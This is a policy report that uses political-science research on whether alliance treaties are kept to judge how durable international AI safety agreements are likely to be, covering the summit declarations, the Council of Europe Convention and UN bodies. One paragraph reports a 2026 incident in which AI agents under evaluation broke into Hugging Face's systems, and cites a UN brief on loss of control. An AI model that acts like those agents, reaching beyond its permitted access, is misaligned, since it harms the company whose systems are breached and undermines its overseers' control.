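# What Alliance Treaty Records Imply for the Durability of International AI Safety Agreements

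## What alliance treaties and AI safety agreements promise

An alliance treaty is a written agreement in which states promise to aid one another in war, stay neutral, refrain from attack, or consult in a crisis. Governments have signed hundreds of them since 1815. Political scientists have coded the terms and checked, war by war, whether the signatories kept their promises. An AI safety agreement is a commitment between states to limit, test, report on, or share information about advanced AI to reduce its dangers. The oldest one with broad support dates from November 2023, so there is very little evidence of whether states will keep such promises.

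The record of alliance treaties is an obvious alternative source of evidence. In both alliances and AI safety agreements, a government promises to do something that may later seriously harm its interests, no world police force can make it comply, and a rival may gain if it keeps its word. But to judge whether states keep their promises, we have to know what they promised, and in both fields that is often less than the agreement's title suggests.

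### Five kinds of obligation

Much of the research on alliances uses a definition by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, adopts it too. Under this definition, an alliance requires a written text, signatures from official representatives of two or more independent states, and at least one promise about what the signatories will do in a war or a crisis that could lead to one. Researchers describe friendly states that cooperate without such a text as aligned rather than allied. The promises in alliance treaties come in five kinds.

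| Obligation | What the state promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | To fight for an ally that comes under attack | United States and Japan, 1960: each will act against an armed attack on either of them in territory that Japan administers |
| Offence | To join an ally's war even if the ally starts it | Prussia and Italy, 1866: Italy will fight Austria if Prussia goes to war within three months |
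| Neutrality | To stay out of an ally's war | Germany and Russia, 1887: each will stay neutral if the other fights a third great power, unless Germany attacks France or Russia attacks Austria-Hungary |
| Non-aggression | Not to attack the other party | Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939: no attack on each other for ten years |
| Consultation | To confer in a crisis | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949, Article 4: members will confer when any of them believes its security is under threat |

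One treaty can contain several of these promises. The North Atlantic Treaty, for instance, has both a consultation clause (Article 4) and a defence obligation (Article 5). The defence obligation is much more burdensome, since a state can fully comply with a consultation clause by attending a meeting, even if it then leaves its ally to fight alone.

### The event that makes a promise apply

Most alliance obligations take effect only when an event named in the treaty occurs. Lawyers call this event the *casus foederis*, Latin for "the case of the treaty". Until it occurs, the allies owe each other nothing under that clause, so an ally that stays out of a war has not broken its promise.

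The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) shows why the conditions in an alliance treaty matter. Its founding treaty of 1954 joined the United States, Pakistan and six other states. The United States limited its duty to act against an armed attack to cases of communist aggression, and agreed only to consult if there was any other attack. In 1971 India, which was not a communist state, attacked Pakistan in the war that created Bangladesh. Storm concludes that the United States therefore had no duty under SEATO to defend Pakistan. Someone who knew only that the two countries were allies and that the United States stayed out of the war would have wrongly recorded a broken promise.

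In a footnote, however, Storm reads a separate 1959 agreement between the United States and Pakistan as committing the Americans to Pakistan's defence in that same war. If so, the same conduct was consistent with one promise and broke another. Judging either state's conduct therefore requires reading every text in force between them.

A treaty can also name the event that triggers it without saying who decides whether that event has happened. The Lieber Institute at West Point describes such a gap in the US-Japan treaty. Article V does not settle whether the United States may invoke collective self-defence before Japan has determined that an armed attack has occurred and asked for help. Japan has consistently maintained that the United States may not. The ambiguity has lasted for more than sixty years, but no war has yet forced the two governments to resolve it.

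Anyone drafting an AI safety agreement has to settle what event triggers it and who determines that the event has occurred. The trigger might be a training run above a compute threshold (a limit or reporting trigger set by the amount of computation used to train an AI model), a dangerous test result, or an AI system gaining access to computers it was never meant to reach. Agreeing on who makes the determination is harder, because one country's companies will usually hold the evidence.

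### Legal form, and the ways a promise ends

Governments make promises in instruments that carry very different weight. A binding treaty creates duties under international law. After signing it, states generally have to ratify it by confirming their consent through their own constitutional procedures. An executive agreement is equally binding internationally, but the government concludes it without the full domestic procedure for treaties. In the United States, that means without the two-thirds Senate vote the Constitution requires for a treaty. The 1959 US agreement with Pakistan was an executive agreement. A political declaration creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores one may lose some goodwill.

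Scholars usually assume that formality makes a promise more believable because it places more burdens on the state making it. Storm lists these burdens as lost autonomy, the effort of integrating with allies, and damage to the state's reputation if it fails to comply. But a declaration may still have value, and a treaty that applies only in narrow circumstances may demand less in practice than a plainly worded declaration.

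Promises also fail in different ways, which call for different remedies. A violation is a failure to do what a treaty requires while still bound by it. The treaty may well survive, as when an ally stays out of a war it had promised to join and both governments prefer to say little about it afterwards. Abrogation ends a treaty before its term by breaking or renouncing its main provisions. Germany abrogated its 1939 non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union by invading in June 1941, when the pact had eight years left to run. Withdrawal is lawful departure by the procedure the treaty provides. Pakistan announced its withdrawal from SEATO in 1972, after the war of 1971, and was released a year later, when the treaty's notice period (the time between announcing withdrawal and being released) ended.

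In this report, durability means how long an agreement constrains its parties. SEATO's members closed the organisation in 1977 but never terminated the underlying treaty, which formally remains in force. By this definition, SEATO ended long ago, even if treaty lists still include it.

### Declarations on AI

States have made most of their promises to one another about AI in political declarations, most of which came out of a series of summits. The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate in identifying the risks. The declaration set no limits and did not require governments to test anything.

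At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further and agreed to work towards shared thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. China took part but did not sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement contained no thresholds. India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with another voluntary declaration.

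Nobody has formally revoked any of these texts, but that is weak evidence of their durability. None has a term, an exit procedure or any means of checking compliance, so none can expire, and it would be difficult to tell when a signatory had broken one. The changing list of signatories is more informative. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both signed the Bletchley text, which committed signatories to the least. China then did not sign the Seoul text on thresholds, and the United States did not sign the Paris text.

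The most ambitious recent text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, does not bind its signatories to anything. It appeared on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatures, from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking that other parties comply) and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. In alliance terms, a commitment to convene at those thresholds would be a consultation obligation with a *casus foederis*, the event that triggers the obligation. The statement remains open for other leaders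 to endorse.

Companies have also made promises, though these are not commitments between states. Most recently, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral pledged shutdown mechanisms in a French initiative, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in November in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

### The Council of Europe Convention

One AI agreement has the form of a binding treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China.

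The Convention does not yet bind anyone. It enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed no other ratification as of late October. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, and at least three of them must be member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so even if all four ratified in December 2026, the Convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

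The Convention's scope is the larger problem for anyone worried about a race. Article 3 lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, and it excludes matters of national defence altogether. It also excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention therefore mostly does not cover a laboratory training its next model or a defence ministry commissioning one, though this is the work through which a country would build a lead.

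SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the principles are so broad and so full of caveats that their enforceability is in doubt. The criticism is fair, although the national security exemption comes with the understanding that exempt activities will respect international law, including human rights law. But the Convention gives no court the power to decide whether a state has invoked the exemption honestly. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The parties handle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

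The SEATO condition and the Convention's exemption both leave a formally binding duty without force when another party might most want to rely on it. A state can also leave the Convention at any time, without giving a reason, on little more than three months' notice, whereas SEATO required a year's notice.

The Convention's purpose is to protect people from abusive uses of AI, and none of this makes it a failure by that standard. It obliges parties to exchange relevant information about risks, as appropriate, including risks that arise in research. But it contains no promise to hold back in a competition, so it is not evidence that states have made one.

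### The UN bodies and a new organisation in Shanghai

The United Nations has created two bodies to study and discuss AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 expert members. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel issued its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both bodies remain active. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), new co-chairs were preparing the second Dialogue in November.

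The Panel's first thematic brief dealt with an incident in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings that stopping the incident is no assurance that people can reliably control such agents, and that a local failure could spread across borders. The brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a term associated with alliances. The Panel can supply evidence that states might use as a basis for an agreement, but neither it nor the Dialogue commits a government to limit anything.

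China has meanwhile sponsored the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia and Brazil among the signatories, and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. China says the body will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, but a treaty that creates an organisation need not restrain what its members build.

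In alliance terms, nearly everything that states have promised one another on AI by December 2026 amounts to consultation, as does the US–China dialogue of September 2026. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) favours talks between governments but argues that the United States would be foolish to accept binding limits, because states whose security or prosperity is at risk "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments". It gives no count of how often this happens. Such counts exist for military alliances, and their estimates of the share of promises kept in war range from about a quarter to about three quarters. Even by the lowest estimate, states kept some promises that required great sacrifice. Which features of an AI safety agreement would make states keep their promises when breaking one could give a state a lead in AI?

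## Working out how often alliance promises are kept

Estimates of how often allies keep their promises differ widely, even though researchers studied much of the same history. They disagreed about which promises to count, which wars tested those promises, and how much help an ally had to give to keep one. Anyone using one of these figures to judge an AI safety agreement needs to know which choices produced it.

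### From a list of wars to a percentage

Researchers start with a standard list of wars between states and check whether any of the states fighting had an alliance in force at the time. Recent work takes its treaty information from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which Leeds and colleagues built. Version 5.1 describes the content of the military alliance agreements that countries signed between 1815 and 2018. Storm counts 265 defence alliances in the data for 1816 to 2003, of which 161 began in 1945 or later.

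The researchers then check each treaty's terms to see whether its *casus foederis* occurred. If it did, an alliance obligation applied, and the war becomes a test case (researchers say "performance opportunity") for whether the allies kept it. They treat each alliance separately, so one war can produce several test cases.

Researchers then code each test case as kept or broken. Under the rules that Leeds and colleagues set out, an ally keeps its promise if it fights on its partner's side or stays neutral, as agreed. An ally that promised only neutrality but fights alongside its partner also counts as keeping its promise. An ally breaks its promise if it fights against its partner, or stays out after promising to fight. The fulfilment rate is the share of test cases coded as kept.

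The measured rate depends on how war and participation in it are defined. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), who extended the count past 1945 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, took both definitions from existing war data. According to Storm, their list includes a conflict only if at least 500 people die in battle within twelve months. A state counts as a participant only if it loses at least 100 people in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops.

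For example, the Six-Day War of 1967, between Israel and several Arab states, produced six test cases in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data. They coded a pact between Egypt and Syria as kept and the other five as broken: the Arab League's treaty, Egypt's pacts with Yemen and with Iraq, Jordan's pact with Saudi Arabia, and a three-way pact among Egypt, Iraq and Jordan. The fulfilment rate for the war is therefore one in six, even though Egypt, Jordan and Syria all fought Israel. The three-way pact presumably counts as broken because Iraq's contribution fell below the threshold.

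One absent ally can therefore cause a whole alliance to be coded as broken. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann coded the pact among Australia, New Zealand and the United States as broken in the Korean War because their version of the war data did not list New Zealand as a participant. Storm points out that a later version does, which would change the coding.

This rule makes large alliances look much less reliable than small ones, even when their individual members are equally reliable. Suppose that each ally keeps its word 90% of the time, independently of the others. If one ally owes help, the alliance passes 90% of its tests. If ten allies owe help and all must provide it, the alliance passes only 35%, and with twenty it passes 12%. An assessor should therefore check whether a published rate describes alliances or allies, and which of the two matters for the agreement being assessed. The alliance-level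 rate is the better guide for a ban that fails if any member defects, while the ally-level rate is better for an agreement to share incident reports, which is still useful if one member stops reporting.

### How the estimates moved

The first two statistical studies, both published in 1980, measured how often a state's allies joined in when it went to war. Sabrosky's *Interstate Alliances* found that allies honoured the alliance in 27% of cases between 1816 and 1965. Siverson and King's *Attributes of National Alliance Membership and War Participation, 1815–1965* put the figure at 23%.

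These figures puzzled theorists, who could not easily explain why governments would negotiate alliances, or why their enemies would take any notice, if allies stayed away three times out of four. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that earlier studies had asked the wrong question. Many treaties apply only against a particular adversary or in a particular region, and many never require anyone to fight. When they compared what allies did from 1816 to 1944 with what each treaty specified, they found that allies fulfilled their obligations 74.5% of the time.

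A hypothetical example shows how the same conduct can produce both results. Suppose that states with an ally went to war 100 times, and the ally joined in 25 of those wars. Counting only whether the ally joined gives a rate of 25%. Suppose also that in 50 of the other 75 cases the promise did not apply, because the treaty did not cover that enemy or region, and that in 12 of the remaining 25 the ally had promised only to stay neutral and did so. The allies then kept 37 of the 50 promises that applied (25 by joining and 12 by staying neutral), or 74%.

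The period that Leeds and colleagues studied ends before the United Nations, nuclear deterrence and nearly all of today's alliances. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the method to 2003 and found that allies kept their promises much less often. Over the whole period, allies kept 50% of all promises and 41% of those in defence pacts. For defence pacts after 1945, the figure was 14%. Storm also cites an unpublished 2003 conference paper by Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay, which found that allies intervened alongside their partners 52% of the time between 1816 and 1991. Storm had that figure only from another article, but it also suggests that including the Cold War lowers the average.

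The most recent estimate is higher again. For *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) collected updated data and calculated the rate several ways, using different sources and counting both by alliance and by ally. They estimate that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years and violated about one third. They too find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly among multilateral alliances, and trace the multilateral result to a few closely related cases.

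| Study | Years | What the researchers counted | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Whether allies did what the treaty specified | 74.5% |
| Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay | 1816–1991 | Whether allies intervened alongside their partners | 52% |
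| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Whether allies did what the treaty specified | 50% (defence pacts 41%; after 1945, 14%) |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | Alliances that war invoked, under several coding rules | About two thirds |

Leeds worked on both studies that report the highest figures, so the figures are not fully independent confirmations of each other. The overlap is no reason to distrust them.

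### The fall after 1945

The 14% figure, which covers the period most like our own, rests on 43 test cases, and allies kept their promises in six of them. Defence pacts had 59 test cases before 1945, and the published percentages imply that allies kept their promises in 36 of them, or 61%.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates compatible with the data) would run from about 48% to 72% for the earlier period and from about 7% to 27% for the later one, so the two ranges would not overlap.

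But the cases are not independent. The later ones come from only 20 wars. Three arose when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, its own ally, in 1956. Another three arose from the fighting between France and Tunisia at Bizerte in 1961, when newly independent African states that had defence pacts with France did not join the French side. The Arab League appears seven times, from the Sinai war of 1956 to the Iraq war of 2003, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded a violation each time.

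The Arab League is the most likely example of the "closely related cases" that Chiba and colleagues mention. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list has fourteen entries labelled "multilateral". All fourteen are violations, and seven of them belong to the League. Its members' repeated failure to fight for one another is good evidence about the League, but it is weaker evidence about multilateral promises in general than seven failures by seven different alliances would be.

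Even so, the League cannot explain the whole decline. Without the fourteen multilateral entries, the fulfilment rate is still only about a fifth. Something else must be lowering the rate, either in how states behaved or in how the researchers measured fulfilment.

### Help that does not count

Storm argues for measurement. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain five test cases for the United States after 1945, and it failed all five. Yet over the same period it held defence commitments to 71 states through 19 alliances, most of which lasted, and many governments still plan their defence around American help.

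Two of the five failures come from the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries under the Rio Treaty and the Charter of the Organization of American States. Defending one would have meant fighting the other, so the United States could not have kept its promises to both.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 is a more instructive failure. On 23 August China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, small islands near its coast where Taiwan had stationed a third of its troops. The United States had promised in a 1954 treaty to "act to meet the common danger" if an armed attack occurred. It sent howitzers and air-to-air missiles, enlarged its nearby fleet to include five aircraft carriers, and escorted Taiwanese supply ships through international waters. On 24 August Chinese torpedo boats attacked a Taiwanese landing ship but withdrew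 when an American destroyer arrived. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October, and Taiwan kept the islands.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann coded this as a violation because American forces never fought. Storm argues that the support appears to have achieved the alliance's purpose, and that American planners were prepared to go much further, including using nuclear weapons. Storm's reading is more convincing here because the treaty required the United States to act, and it did.

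The post-war rate for defence pacts would rise from 14% to 22% if we counted both Taiwan crises, in 1954–55 and 1958, as promises kept, corrected the entry for New Zealand, and dropped the two impossible cases from the Football War. Allies would still have failed to keep their promises in nearly four cases in five.

A broader definition of support can hide broken promises. Storm suggests replacing the choice between "kept" and "broken" with a scale that gives credit for arms, bases, intelligence and political backing. But an ally may send weapons because they are enough, as in 1958, or because it wants to avoid sending soldiers it has promised. If both count as support, almost no ally would ever count as failing. A scale would need to start from what the treaty requires, which many treaties after 1945 leave vague.

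### Alliances that never face a test

Storm's other criticism is harder to answer by correcting individual cases. The method counts an alliance only when states go to war with each other, which has become less common. Terrorist attacks do not qualify, so the method leaves out the only time NATO has invoked its defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Storm finds that 53% of the 104 defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 faced at least one test, compared with only 19% of the 178 active between 1945 and 2003. The post-war fulfilment rate is therefore based on about one alliance in five, and NATO as a whole is not among them. Relatively weak states make up much of the sample. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear weapons may have kept the major powers' alliances out of the sample by deterring attacks on them.

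This matters because there is good reason to think that war does not test alliances at random. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the treaties that are signed or tested are not typical of all treaties. Long's *A Winning Proposition?* summarises one such effect, from a 1995 model by Smith. One state considers attacking a second, which has an alliance with a third, and estimates whether the third will intervene. If it expects the alliance to hold, it is less likely to attack, and an alliance that is never attacked does not appear in the data. In Smith's model, almost all alliances are reliable because states form only those that benefit them, but the unreliable ones are overrepresented in the wars we observe because attackers target alliances they expect to fail.

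Suppose that out of 100 alliances, 80 are firm and 20 are shaky. Members of the firm alliances would keep their promises 95% of the time, and members of the shaky ones 30% of the time. If war tested every alliance once, we would expect 76 firm alliances and 6 shaky ones to hold, so the true fulfilment rate is 82%.

Now let attackers choose. They test 10% of the firm alliances and 60% of the shaky ones.

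| | Firm | Shaky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Share tested | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Number tested | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Expected to hold when tested | 7.6 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Fulfilment rate among those tested | 95% | 30% | 56% |

A researcher who counts only the wars will report 56%, which is 26 percentage points below the true rate, even if every case is coded correctly. The share tested in this example, 20%, is close to the share Storm found for the post-war period.

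Unfortunately, we can't work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Suppose instead that only 40 of the 100 alliances were firm, and that attackers tested both kinds equally often. The researcher would again report 56%, but this time it would be the true rate. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how firm the untested alliances are, which is what we were trying to find out.

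Evidence on disputes that stop short of war supports part of Smith's argument and complicates the rest. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, studied militarised disputes that challengers began against members of defensive alliances. They treated an alliance as doubtful if an ally's military strength had recently changed, which outsiders can see. Challengers targeted members of doubtful alliances more often, as Smith would predict, but those disputes were the least likely to escalate. Their explanation is that a state unsure of its ally would rather make concessions than risk a war.

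Two filters therefore work in opposite directions. A weak alliance is more likely to attract a challenge, but its members are more likely to back down before the challenge becomes a war and enters the count. Suppose the 8 firm and 12 shaky alliances in the example face disputes, and half of the disputes with firm alliances end in war but only a quarter of those with shaky ones do. That leaves 4 firm and 3 shaky alliances in the data. The observed rate is then 67%, which is 15 points below the true rate instead of 26. With other numbers, the gap could shrink further or even reverse. Selection by attackers probably makes alliances look less reliable than they are, but adding a fixed number of points would not reliably correct for it.

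Not every recorded violation is an artefact of this kind. Long contrasts Smith's explanation with others that Fearon proposed in 1997, including that a state's reasons for fighting may change after it signs. In that case, an alliance that was sound at first did fail later. Leeds argued in 2003 that the two explanations overlap, because outsiders can often see such changes and may target the alliance as a result.

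Treating unchallenged alliances as reliable also raises a practical problem. Storm proposes that an alliance that deters attack should count in its members' favour. Some alliances surely do deter attack, but others go untested because nobody wanted to attack them. Storm mentions Kuo's finding that members of unchallenged alliances tend to be more democratic and to trade more with each other. Researchers associate both traits with less conflict, so the treaty may have contributed little to these members' peace. Gaubatz has used an alliance's duration as a measure, but SEATO's case shows that it is no better a guide to reliability.

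### Promises that ask for little

A second selection effect pushes the fulfilment rate up rather than down, because governments can choose promises they would have kept without a treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in 1996 in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states comply with most treaties even though enforcement is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people suppose. Downs and colleagues answered that compliance may be high because most treaties ask for so little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the more enforcement it takes to prevent that.

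If they are right, an assessor who applies a high compliance rate from shallow treaties to a deep one will be badly wrong. A limit on training advanced AI models would be deep for any government that believed it was ahead or could catch up.

The alliance record gives the argument some support. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states kept 50% of promises of all kinds but only 41% of defence pacts. The 50% includes the defence pacts, so states must have kept more than half of their other promises. A state can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which is often what it would have preferred anyway.

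Governments also limit their promises on purpose. In an earlier article, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds examined the design of alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to contain promises to consult in future rather than to fight. When democracies did sign defence pacts, they were more likely to specify limits on when the duty to fight applied. The researchers' explanation is that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking a commitment, so they design commitments they are likely to fulfil. Some of the reliability we observe therefore comes from careful drafting.

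Defence pacts are a good reply to Downs and colleagues, however. They are about as deep as promises between states can be, because keeping one means going to war. Before 1945, allies fought in about 61% of the cases that tested a pact. Some of them would have fought without a treaty, since states tend to ally with countries whose survival matters to them. But a promise to fight is hard to dismiss as one that asks for little, so the argument from shallow promises cannot account for most of that 61%.

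A limited promise may also be worth having. If a government will accept a duty to report dangerous test results but would break a duty to stop training, the reporting duty achieves more. But it would be a mistake to treat a good record of reporting as evidence that the government would keep the harder promise to stop training.

A treaty may change what its members do, or it may merely identify those who would have behaved well regardless. Political scientists debated this question using a monetary agreement. Members of the International Monetary Fund may accept obligations under Article VIII of its charter, which include not restricting payments for ordinary international trade. Simmons's 2000 article *International Law and State Behavior* found that countries which accepted those obligations were less likely to impose such restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment constrained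 them.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein objected that the countries which signed were different from the start. Their conditions and intentions made compliance easier, and some of these do not show up in standard data. Once von Stein's statistical model allowed for this, the commitment appeared to have much less effect of its own. On this account, the treaty mostly separated countries that were ready to comply from those that were not. Simmons and Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They compared signatories with non-signatories that had closely matching measurable characteristics, and still found that signing made a difference. Their method cannot rule out differences that nobody measured, and von Stein's depends on assumptions about how those hidden differences work. Neither side settled the matter, and a treaty can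 both screen countries and constrain them.

Screening is a problem for a drafter who hopes to bring in a reluctant government. If past treaties worked mainly by screening, their fulfilment rates describe willing states, and the rate will fall when diplomatic pressure persuades an unwilling one to sign. Screening matters less to an assessor who only wants to forecast whether existing signatories will comply, because a country that signed intending to comply probably will.

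### A figure to start from

For a specific promise between a few states, the best single starting point is a two-thirds chance that it will be kept. This figure comes from the most recent data, covers the longest period, and reflects more than one way of counting. For a demanding promise that many states must all keep, about half is more prudent. That is close to the 50% and 52% that researchers found once they included the Cold War, and it allows for the poor record of multilateral alliances since 1945. Both starting points are judgements, and the features of a particular agreement may justify moving either one up or down by fifteen percentage points or more.

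The early figures of 23% and 27% are poor guides because allies were counted as unreliable for not doing things they had never promised. The 74.5% is a reasonable estimate for its period, but that period ended in 1944, and states could keep some of the promises by not fighting. The 14% comes from a sample too small and unusual to provide a general rate, but it is still a reason to doubt that modern states have become better at keeping their word.

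All of these figures are rates per test, not the chance that an agreement will survive a year or a decade. Most alliances since 1945 have never faced a test. For those that face several, the chance that members keep their promises every time is lower than the rate for a single test. If that rate is two-thirds and the tests are independent, the chance that they keep their promises through three tests is about 30%.

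## Checking how far the alliance record applies to AI agreements

The starting figures of two-thirds and one half describe what allies did once a war required them to act on their promises. A limit on AI training would rarely be tested by a single event like that. A government that accepts a compute threshold has to stay under it every day, and other governments may be unable to tell whether it does. How far the alliance figures apply to AI depends on how much these differences matter.

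### A defence pact and an AI limit side by side

| | Defence pact | Limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | An attack named in the treaty, which may never happen | Nothing: the duty applies every day |
| Whether a breach is visible | Almost always, because an ally's absence from a war is public | Often not, because a forbidden training run can look like ordinary computing |
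| What a breach gains | The state avoids the cost of a war | The state may gain a lead over those that comply |
| How long the others have to respond | Very little, because the war has already begun | Some months if they notice new construction, perhaps none if the run uses existing chips |

A limit that applies every day does not produce separate tests to count, so the useful measure is the chance of a breach in a given year. If each of two governments has a 95% chance of complying in any one year, independent of the other government and of other years, the chance that both comply for ten years is only 36%. With five governments, it is 8%.

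Alliance researchers can see what countries did. They disagree about whether American help to Taiwan in 1958 was enough, but not about what the United States sent. Under an agreement to limit AI training, it would often be unclear what a country had done.

The gains from breaking a commitment also differ. An ally that stays out of a war saves lives and money. A government that secretly exceeds a training limit may gain a lead over its rivals, and that lead is larger the more strictly they comply.

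The time to respond to a breach could be short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. If the leading country made no progress under a limit, a breach that stayed hidden for half a year could erase most of a seven-month lead.

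Some duties in AI agreements are much closer to those in alliance treaties. A promise to report a serious incident, or to confer once a model crosses a danger threshold, requires nothing until that event occurs. Each such event tests whether a government keeps its promise, and doing so demands far less of it than fighting a war. The alliance figures are a reasonable starting point for these duties, provided that other parties would learn of the event even if the government didn't disclose it.

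### Which findings carry over

Some findings should carry over because they do not depend on war. A good record on easy obligations is still poor evidence about hard ones, and an agreement that any one member can wreck is still less reliable than its average member. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) linked violations to changes in a state's power or politics after it signed, and such changes can undermine a promise about AI just as easily.

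The alliance percentages do not carry over to a training limit that governments must obey every day. Smith argues that the percentages understate reliability because attackers pick on weak alliances, which leaves successes out of the record. That argument does not carry over either, because the government that would gain from a breach, rather than an outside attacker, decides when to test a training limit. It will prefer a time when it expects nobody to notice, so the record would be missing breaches and compliance would look better than it was.

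Reputation also works differently in AI agreements than in alliances. Finke assumes an agreement whose members have no technical means of halting one another's AI development, and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a secret breach does not damage a government's reputation until someone discovers it.

Alliance duties mostly require burdensome action, so a government that does nothing breaks its promise, whereas AI limits require restraint. This restraint is difficult, even though it sounds easier than action, because companies are already training larger models for profit and a government that accepts a limit has to stop them. The closest precedents are treaties in which states gave up something they had reason to do.

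### Promises not to attack and promises to stay out

Neutrality and non-aggression pacts both require restraint, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states kept 78% of neutrality promises in wartime and only 37% of non-aggression promises. A neutral state only has to stay out of somebody else's war, whereas a non-aggression pact requires a state to give up a possible gain at the other party's expense. An agreement between rivals to limit AI training requires the same thing, so the 37% figure is more relevant. But that figure is too pessimistic, because it leaves out pacts that were never tested by war.

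The neutrality pact that Japan and the Soviet Union signed in April 1941 shows how such a promise can hold and then fail. Japan stayed out when Germany invaded the Soviet Union two months later, and the Soviet Union stayed out of Japan's war with the United States for more than three years. Each had a dangerous enemy elsewhere and wanted a quiet border. By August 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan was close to defeat, and the Soviet Union attacked Japan although the pact had about eight months left.

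Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007), in *Allying for Peace*, avoided the problem of counting only wars by measuring how long pairs of allied states stayed at peace between 1816 and 2001. Their data contain 3,695 periods of alliance, of which 135 ended in a clash where both sides used force. They counted how many of three pledges each pair had made, which were to refrain from force, to give no help to each other's enemies, and to stay out of each other's domestic affairs. Each additional pledge was associated with a fall of more than a third in the risk of a clash at any given time. For pairs that had made all three, the risk was 75% lower.

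The result held when Long and colleagues accounted for the fact that states do not choose their allies at random. They could not account for why some allies pledge not to attack each other and others do not, and another of their results suggests that the reason matters. Alliances with a permanent commission to arbitrate disputes had more than three times the risk of a clash. It is more likely that states set up these commissions when they already expect to quarrel than that the commissions cause fighting. In the same way, states may pledge not to attack each other when they already expect peace.

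Research on why states sign these pacts supports the same conclusion. Lupu and Poast (2016) examined 137 non-aggression pacts from 1900 to 2001, of which 14 were multilateral. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?*, they compared the groups of states that signed with 10,531 randomly drawn cases in which no pact formed. They scored each group from zero to one on how common it was for members to have ended a rivalry with one another in the previous ten years. The average score was 0.037 among groups that signed and 0.007 among those that did not. After allowing for shared threats, distance, military power and other factors, they estimated that a group at the top of the scale was more than five times as likely to sign as one at the bottom.

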